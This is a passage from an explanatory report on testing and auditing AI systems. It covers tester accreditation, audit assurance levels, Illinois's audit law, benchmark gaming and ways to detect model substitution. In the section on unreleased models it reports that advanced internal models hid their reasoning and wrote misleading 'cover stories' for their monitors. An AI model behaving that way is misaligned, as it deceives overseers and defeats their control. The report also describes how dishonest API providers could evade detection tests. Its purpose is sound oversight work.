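| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to | Often voluntary too, but a law can compel it |
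| Independence | May depend on the developer for fees and future work | Public money, but governments may also want to promote AI or protect relations with developers |
| Publication | Depends on the contract | No need to please a client, but may keep results secret for security or political reasons |

Government testers don't always get better access, as the short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. The EU is an exception because its AI Office has legal powers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, welcomed draft rules that would let official evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and give them any access the developer's employees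 have.

How much gets published also doesn't depend simply on whether the tester is a government body or a private one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on their risks and let it publish without needing their approval. The US government has refused to release even the terms of its early-access arrangement. When Scale AI, a private company, agreed to test models in partnership with the US institute, developers could choose whether the institute saw the results. That choice may attract more developers, but those with bad results have the most reason to withhold them from the institute.

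### What the leading developers will accept

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons. The Forum acknowledges that the first use has weaknesses, because a reviewer who only reads documents can't see whether safeguards work as intended.

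The Forum wants outside testing to complement internal testing, with testers receiving only "the minimum information necessary". Developers would choose when to bring testers in and how deeply they look. This protects secrets and saves scarce experts for the models that need them most, but the developer's choices about scope, timing and access can bias the results.

The Forum also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But the developer's own tests usually determine how far away the model seems to be. If those tests understated the model's ability, the developer would order only limited confirmation when a thorough check was needed. An outsider should have a chance to question the estimated distance before anyone relies on it.

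The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less discretion. For models with systemic risk, signatories must test the model themselves and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it. A signatory can skip the external testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

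The Code also provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest advances or when a release depends on the result. That would be a sensible starting point for the AI Office. The exception for a failed search for testers also gives regulators a reason to care about the supply of competent testers and who judges their competence.

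### Accrediting the testers

Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026 and introduced it on 14 October. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation wants businesses to have more confidence in the testers and, as a result, in the products they test (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*).

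The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out criteria for accrediting firms that test AI. Assessors check the testing services a firm says it can provide against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. They also check that the firm has a relevant track record, sound finances, enough capacity, and abilities that match its claimed business. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore, which helps the local industry but has no bearing on competence. Firms pay no fee, so the foundation loses no income by rejecting one, but it wants to build up the industry and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers.

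The published list of criteria doesn't include independence, although Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said in May that accreditation would let testers prove "there is independence". A firm could meet every criterion and still depend on one large client, so the clinic would have to address that risk in its contract. By contrast, California's SB 813, a law from September 2026, lets a state agency recognise organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", though no developer has to hire one.

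The clinic should also ask what a firm's accreditation covers, because a firm that is good at finding harmful content may know little about medicine. CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit, has a separate scheme for security testing, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

### Accreditation while the methods are changing

Accreditation usually means more when everyone agrees on the method, as food laboratories do for measuring salt. AI testers have no agreed method yet, though Singapore is trying to establish one.

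Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes the proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It would cover benchmarking, red teaming, documentation and the interpretation of results. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks and is contributing to the standard, expects it to address what makes a benchmark useful.

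*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* had reached the end of its first vote as a proposal by 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. A year later, ISO listed it at stage 20.00, meaning it was a registered project with a working group's draft. It still faced committee review and further voting. ISO classes it as a technical specification, which it uses for subjects that are still developing. The scope is limited to systems that take in text and produce text, so an agent that could cancel the wrong patient's appointment would need testing beyond what the document covers.

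Government institutes published guidance sooner, but it is also narrow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to define what they want to measure, record every change to the test and compare automated scores with human ones. It leaves out red teaming, agents and the interpretation of results, which are among the hardest parts of a tester's job.

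Kalkar and colleagues point out that a tester can perfectly apply a method that doesn't support the conclusion. For example, if a firm relied on the mistaken footnote about rare failures in IMDA's Starter Kit, assessors who checked its work against the kit might well approve it.

Kalkar and colleagues would still start accrediting testers now, but only for what assessors can already verify, such as expertise and record-keeping, and would add validated methods as they appear. They work in AI evaluation and would benefit from a larger market, but their approach seems right because waiting for settled methods would leave buyers with only testers' advertisements to go on. Singapore's one-year limit helps because a firm has to show each year that it has kept up. An Ohio bill would go further and let the state withdraw a licence if a tester's methods became obsolete.

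A better safeguard is to measure what testers find. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an examiner works on samples whose correct answers the organisers know, sometimes without being told it is a test. An accreditor could do the same with a chatbot that contains 20 planted faults. The firm could use any method, so the exercise would remain useful as methods changed, provided the accreditor kept inventing new faults. One round would give only a rough estimate, because a firm that found 16 of the 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The foundation's published criteria don't include such a test, but the clinic could run a small one by putting a few wrong doses into the leaflets in a test copy of the chatbot and checking whether the tester reports them.

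## Auditing a developer's claims and practices

Someone has to examine the company that trained the model underlying the clinic's chatbot to find out who approved the model's release, how well the company guards the weights, and what it does with models it has never sold. A tester couldn't learn these things by asking the chatbot about dosages, even if the answers exposed every planted fault.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. A developer usually runs many models at once, including experimental versions and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the best-known model may be the best behaved. The company can also relax a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when an agent splits a harmful job into innocent-looking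 steps. And a company can protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without the company's filters.

### Models that outsiders never see

Unreleased models are the hardest part of an AI company for outsiders to judge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these unreleased models can be released safely. The models were reportedly difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problems are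 fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

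The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how typical their views are. Readers can't check the companies' replies either. An auditor could check much of what the sources and companies say by reading the results of the containment tests, finding out who uses the models inside the company and with what permissions, and comparing Anthropic's account of the delay with its training records. These checks matter even if the models never go on sale, because unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mills.

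### What a full audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing" for companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would assess these companies against their own policies, the law and good industry practice.

They would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse**, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
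- **Information security**, including theft of weights or customers' data.
- **Harm that develops between people and AI systems**, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

California's and New York's laws on severe risks leave out the last of these. The proposal leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Auditors would need to use versions of a model without its safeguards, read incident reports and meeting notes, interview staff, and see how the company used its computing power. A company could divide its most sensitive secrets among several auditors so that no one person saw them all. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

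To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because many experts own some and excluding them all might leave too few. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer in either direction.

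Each audit finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse when those conditions changed. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, but would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since a thorough audit could show with high confidence that its safeguards are terrible. The cost estimates are rough.

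| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, from the outside, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | There are no glaring problems with this system |
| 2: moderate | Several systems, partly from the inside; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
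| 3: high | Every model, including its weights; any decision, process or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | There are no major undisclosed training runs or serious safety gaps |
| 4: very high | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat |

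At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and would learn little about the company's other models.

A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and asks staff how they really make decisions. This can expose carelessness or show that the company published only its best results, but it probably won't uncover a secret the company has worked hard to keep.

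At level 3, the lead auditor stays for years and follows major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company pays. At level 4, which borrows from arms control, several independently chosen teams check one another's work, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and inspectors take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the United States and China might need this level before they can trust each other to keep an agreement on AI safety.

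They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

To verify a developer's claims, auditors would have to know that they had seen everything. This is difficult because an employee can switch off a safeguard in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for all of a company's computing power could expose a hidden training run, but it is technically hard to do well.

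The records an auditor would need to verify a company's claims also contain the company's secrets. A company can use a "zero-knowledge proof" to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but the method still takes too much computing power to be practical at scale. In one trial, two parties tested a model without sharing their information with each other, but the model was small and not in commercial use.

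The third difficulty is that a company can change its systems minutes after an inspection, so checking has to be continuous. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer states, "No model is released before its safety tests are complete." An auditor would first have to establish what "released" and "complete" mean. "Released" might mean sold to the public, or it might also cover a preview for a few business customers or use by the company's own staff. "Complete" might mean only that the tests had finished running, in which case the claim would be true even of a model that failed every test. The developer might agree that a release is the first use by anyone outside the company other than testers, and that tests are complete when a named manager has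 signed the results.

At level 1, the auditor examines one model, which went on sale on 12 May. The developer supplies its release policy, a test report signed on 8 May and a written statement that it followed the policy. The auditor interviews the head of safety and runs some tests. These checks would expose a missing test or a report with the wrong date. But the auditor can't tell whether someone backdated the signature, or whether a business customer had been using the model since April. The auditor could fairly conclude, "The documents we saw for this model are consistent with the claim."

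At level 2, the auditor looks at every release in the past year and relies mainly on direct evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Records: every version of the release policy | Whether the developer dropped a required test shortly before a launch |
| Records: test plans and results, including abandoned runs | Whether each required test finished, and for which version |
| Records: release checklists, meeting notes and exceptions | Who approved the release, when, and what they knew |
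| Interviews: the staff who ran the tests | Whether anyone pressed them to stop early or sign unfinished work |
| Interviews: the manager who signed, and the product team | Whether their accounts agree with each other and the records |
| Interviews: the engineers who launched the model | Whether they could launch it without a signature |
| Logs: test systems | When each test really started and ended |
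| Logs: customer access and billing | When the first outsider used each model |
| Logs: computing use | Activity that doesn't match any model on the developer's list |

The auditor should build the list of releases from the access and billing logs, because a developer's own list could leave out releases that reflect badly on it. Suppose the logs show 40 releases, and in two of them a customer had access before the tests were complete. An auditor who checked ten releases at random would have about a 56% chance of missing both. Comparing the access and test dates is quick, so the auditor should do it for all 40 releases and conduct interviews for a smaller number.

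The auditor could then report that the claim was false in two of 40 cases and explain why. If all 40 had passed, the auditor could say that the developer had kept its promise for every release in the logs. This conclusion would still assume that the logs were genuine and complete, which takes a level 3 or 4 audit to establish. Confirming that the model in the test log is the one customers used is a separate technical problem.

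### Reviews so far

Most reviews that companies have allowed are narrower than this. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would secretly sabotage people's work. METR reviewed the company's reasoning, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. It agreed that the risk was very low, although it had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

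OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They examined how OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain the model to be more dangerous, and read unpublished drafts of the risk assessment. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others. The reviewers therefore influenced the method, but they didn't audit how the company decides on releases.

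METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 came closer to examining a company's practices because they focused on how Anthropic monitors its own agents.

Outsiders can sometimes check compliance without special access. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports on a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its Astra models. Even if that is true, OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing them, and an auditor inside the company could find out whether it did.

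OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards. How useful any resulting audits are will depend on what the auditors can see and publish.

### The audit duty in Illinois

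Illinois has made independent audits compulsory. California and New York have similar laws but don't require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. It defines large developers by the same revenue and computing thresholds as California.

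The auditor must have shown competence and have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. It can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare 40 releases, so a developer that abused these restrictions could seriously weaken the audit.

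The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material failures
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff enough power to enforce its rules
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used
- the names of those involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has broken the law before.

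The audit covers one section of the law, which requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover risks from models used only inside the company, so an auditor could look into some of the worries Mills reported. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model. The auditor would have to check that the developer finished all safety tests before release only if the developer had committed to that in its plan. Otherwise, the developer could release a model with unfinished tests and still pass. The audit does not cover the separate duty to report serious incidents to the state.

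A developer may be able to comply by following a federal rule instead, if the rule requires equivalent audits and Illinois has approved it. OpenAI has endorsed a federal proposal for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### What financial auditing suggests

Supporters often compare AI auditors with accountants, as the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, does in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Accountants have shown that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records without ruining it, but the profession has also had major failures.

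Auditors can be reluctant to report problems partly because the company they audit pays them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees by reporting a serious problem, and it had helped design some of the work it was auditing. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted such consulting, but auditors still depend on their clients for fees.

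AI companies have already tried to influence what their auditors publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarises an October 2026 Reuters report on the companies' negotiations with independent auditors. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as a way to protect confidential information. The power to approve a whole report amounts to a veto, which the clinic should refuse to grant in its own contract.

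One remedy from finance is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult in such a small industry. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House agreement for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need either more clients or a higher limit from regulators. Paying auditors from a common fund, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, deals with the problem more directly. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, but under the White House agreement the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

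Another objection is that nobody has settled how to audit an AI company. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted, detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Auditors could end up just checking that the right documents exist, and companies would learn to produce them.

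This is a good reason to distrust a sweeping verdict that a company is "safe", but it doesn't justify delaying a check on whether a test finished before a launch, which mostly requires two reliable dates.

There are also very few people qualified to do these audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They suggest pairing these specialists with large accounting and security firms, and training academics to do some of the work. Accountants already know how to trace a decision through a company's records. One lead auditor would have to take responsibility for the whole report, so nobody could blame a gap on a subcontractor.

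Even a competent audit can give false comfort. The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance, a difference accountants call the "expectations gap". Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Wirecard's auditor approved the German payments company's accounts for years before it collapsed in 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist.

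AI audits at levels 1 and 2 aren't designed to catch determined deception. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, scope and exclusions, but few readers will know what "moderate assurance" means. A plain warning on the first page would work better: "We would probably not have discovered a problem that the company deliberately hid."

Brundage and colleagues' main remedy for bad auditing is a body that oversees the auditors. The United States created one for accountants after Enron's collapse, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards, inspects audits of listed companies and can punish audit firms. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit whose standards need government approval and whose board includes many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and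 withdraw a careless firm's credentials. Accrediting product testers, as Singapore does, is a useful start, but an oversight body would also examine completed audits.

The accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking in audits, so oversight hasn't solved the problem. But without the inspections, investors would know much less about which audits to doubt. A similar board for AI audits seems worth creating before most of those audits take place, since the accounting board was created only after investors had lost their money.

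### What internal auditors add

A company can also employ its own auditors, who work separately from the teams that build and sell its products. Ideally they report to the board, so that a product manager can't overrule them. They work there all year and already have access to many of the company's secrets. In the invented developer's case, they could compare the test and access dates before each launch and stop any launch that was too early. An outside auditor who arrived months later could only report the early launch.

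Internal auditors can also make outside audits cheaper. If they keep good records, the outside auditor can recheck a sample instead of starting from scratch. One of Anthropic's own teams and an outside organization, METR, both reviewed the company's sabotage report, so readers could compare their opinions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that internal auditors alone aren't independent enough for outsiders to rely on. For example, two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, partly through employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

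Illinois gives AI companies' safety staff some protection. Large developers must let them report serious dangers anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and show the reports to directors at least every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. An outside auditor could ask for a list of every launch that internal auditors or other staff objected to, and find out who overruled each objection.

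## Keeping published results true of the model in use

An auditor who confirms that every test finished before launch may still not know whether the company tested the model it launched. In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with its ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The model ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had entered a version tuned to appeal to voters, and the version it released to the public did not give the expressive, emoji-filled replies that people had voted for.

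Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta had not explained that the result didn't apply to the public model. LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models.

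Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated that May, the public ranking includes only models that anyone can use. Companies can still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the scores in private, so they can release whichever scored highest, perhaps partly by luck. If LMArena tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it marks their scores as provisional until the public has cast 2,000 new votes. This rule is sensible, but a limit lower than ten would be better.

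### Detecting a substituted model

Most customers reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send questions and receive replies. Several companies may offer the same openly available model this way. A provider can cut its costs by "quantising" the model (storing its numbers less precisely) or by sending some questions to a cheaper model. The clinic's software firm would see only the replies, not these changes.

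Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester puts the same questions to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, many times each. The tester then measures how similar the replies are by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word), and calculates

distance = similarity within the trusted replies + similarity within the provider's replies − 2 × similarity between the two groups

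Suppose the trusted model starts its answer to a dosage question with "One" 80% of the time and "Take" 20% of the time, while the provider's model uses each word half the time. Two replies from the trusted model start with the same word 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two replies from the provider's model match 50% of the time, and a reply from one model matches a reply from the other 50% of the time. The distance is the sum of the two within-model rates minus twice the between-model rate, or 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. For identical models, it would be zero apart from chance variation. To account for that variation, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

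In simulations with about ten replies to each question, the test typically caught 77% of altered models. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate they used in the simulations, 31 services running those weights unchanged would produce only one or two such results. A difference doesn't prove fraud, though, because a provider may have added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings.

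*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could try to evade these tests. It could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use the cheaper model for a random share of questions. Asking the model its name helps little, since the provider can instruct it to give a false one. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised version, but the programs did no better than chance.

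*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that substitute a cheaper model only some of the time. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each reply by how unlikely that model would be to produce it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower all the scores, so the tester first corrects for that shift. The tester then counts the replies whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above what is expected for the advertised model. Too many high scores suggest that another model wrote some of the replies.

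When a provider substituted 10% of replies, this test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 questions. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time, and an audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. But in one set-up it never caught an older model from the same family supplying 10% of replies, even with 400 questions. The test also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

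Resellers are a particular risk for closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. Of the 24 connections tested, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic replies. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The study examined only three resellers closely, and its check doesn't prove which model was running. Still, the clinic should ask its software firm where it buys access, because a score from the official service would be no guide to the answers it gets if patients' questions went through a reseller like these.

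### Proving which model ran

A developer that wants customers to trust its results can offer stronger evidence than a pattern in the replies. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that connects a test result to a particular model and then to the replies users receive. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. This is a hash, like the one the clinic could publish for its hidden test questions.
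2. The developer and the tester choose a computer with protected hardware, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what is running. The hardware sends them a signed list of the software it has loaded, which they compare with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Neither sees the other's secrets.
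4. The hardware runs the test and calculates fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. It signs a record of these and the result with a key that nobody can extract from the chip. The record goes into a public log.
5. When the developer offers the model to users, protected hardware calculates the fingerprint again and refuses to run a model that doesn't match. It can also sign each reply, so that a user's software can check which model wrote it.

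Calculating the fingerprint for every reply would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that calculates it once, when the model starts, and includes it in later records.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a small Llama model on protected general-purpose processors. They report that the test cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. The second figure is too low because it compares the GPU with unprotected processors. Their prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the protected test and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. They also had to quantise the model to fit it into the protected memory, and it scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the fuller version. A developer that serves the fuller version would therefore be publishing a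 score for a slightly different model.

GPUs with built-in protection have removed most of the slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4% to 8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

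Developers have started to try this with real tests. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes an early trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the team tested it with biology questions on protected H100 chips. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August using a version of Google's own Gemini Flash Lite and confidential questions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls it the first test of such a model in which neither side could see the other's material. Hiding the questions prevents a developer from training on them, which matters as much as confirming the model's identity.

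People who use protected hardware still have to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by proving mathematically that a particular model produced a reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual steps. The provider first commits to the weights, which prevents it from changing them later. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. The checker can verify a sum much faster by sending the provider random challenges than by adding up every term. Each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A provider that had cheated would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

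The checker needs seconds at most to verify a proof, but the provider needs much longer to produce one. For a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, Xia and colleagues report that one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving one pass for each of the clinic's 400 test questions would take almost four days. Xia and colleagues also list a company's report of a system that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, but they warn that such figures aren't directly comparable.

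Proofs that are faster to produce check less of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to its whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The checker then inspects the values along one path through the network. The provider has to reveal some of the weights, and the proof is about 18 times larger than the full proof.

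For now, protected hardware is the more practical choice for most developers. Proof of this kind would also help auditors reach the two highest assurance levels.

Even a perfect proof would not show that the test was good. The clinic's test, for example, would still leave out children's syrup. A developer could also publish only its best run, unless the log included every test the developer started. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds that many systems record only which software started up, so the model file has to be fingerprinted separately.

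The weights are also only one part of a product. Three times in 2025, someone changed the system instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, either without proper approval or through a faulty update. That same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases. Checking the weights would not have revealed any of these problems. The signed record for the clinic's chatbot would have to include the system instructions, the filter settings and the leaflets as well as the model.

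### When a result expires

A published score can become outdated without anyone at the clinic changing the chatbot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model connections for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of a reply. They found 37 suspected changes they could not explain, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't answer. Without the providers' confirmation, nobody can tell how many of the 37 were real or whether they made the replies worse.

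The monitoring totaled about 43 years across all the connections, so the average was 0.86 suspected changes per connection per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−0.86t), which is about 19% for three months, 35% for six months and 58% for a year. An annual retest would therefore be too infrequent for a typical connection, although the rate varied greatly between providers and OpenAI's 19 connections had no suspected changes.

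Hourly monitoring by this method costs about $0.14 a year at one OpenAI model's prices. But only 23% of the connections the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided the probabilities it needs. The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the replies. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can make it favor one of them. The team tried it on 131 connections. Either method can alert the clinic's software firm to a change, but the firm would still have to run the full test to find out whether the change had done any harm.

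IMDA recommends retesting on a schedule, after user feedback that reveals a gap, and after a significant change to the application. It suggests running a smaller selection of the original tests for a scheduled review and repeating the same benchmarks after a significant change. Repeating the benchmarks is a good way to find new mistakes on topics they already cover, but it can't reveal problems with new users or features, so the clinic should add questions whenever the chatbot's use changes.

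| What changed | What the clinic tests again | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Everything, with some new hidden questions | The clinic replaces it before the new version goes live |
| System instructions or filters | Everything, including misuse requests and innocent questions | The same |
| One medicine leaflet | Questions about that medicine, and a sample about similar ones | New date for the leaflet |
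| Daily timetable | A few automatic checks each morning | No change unless a check fails |
| New users, such as Spanish speakers | New questions written with their help | "Not tested" until the results are ready |
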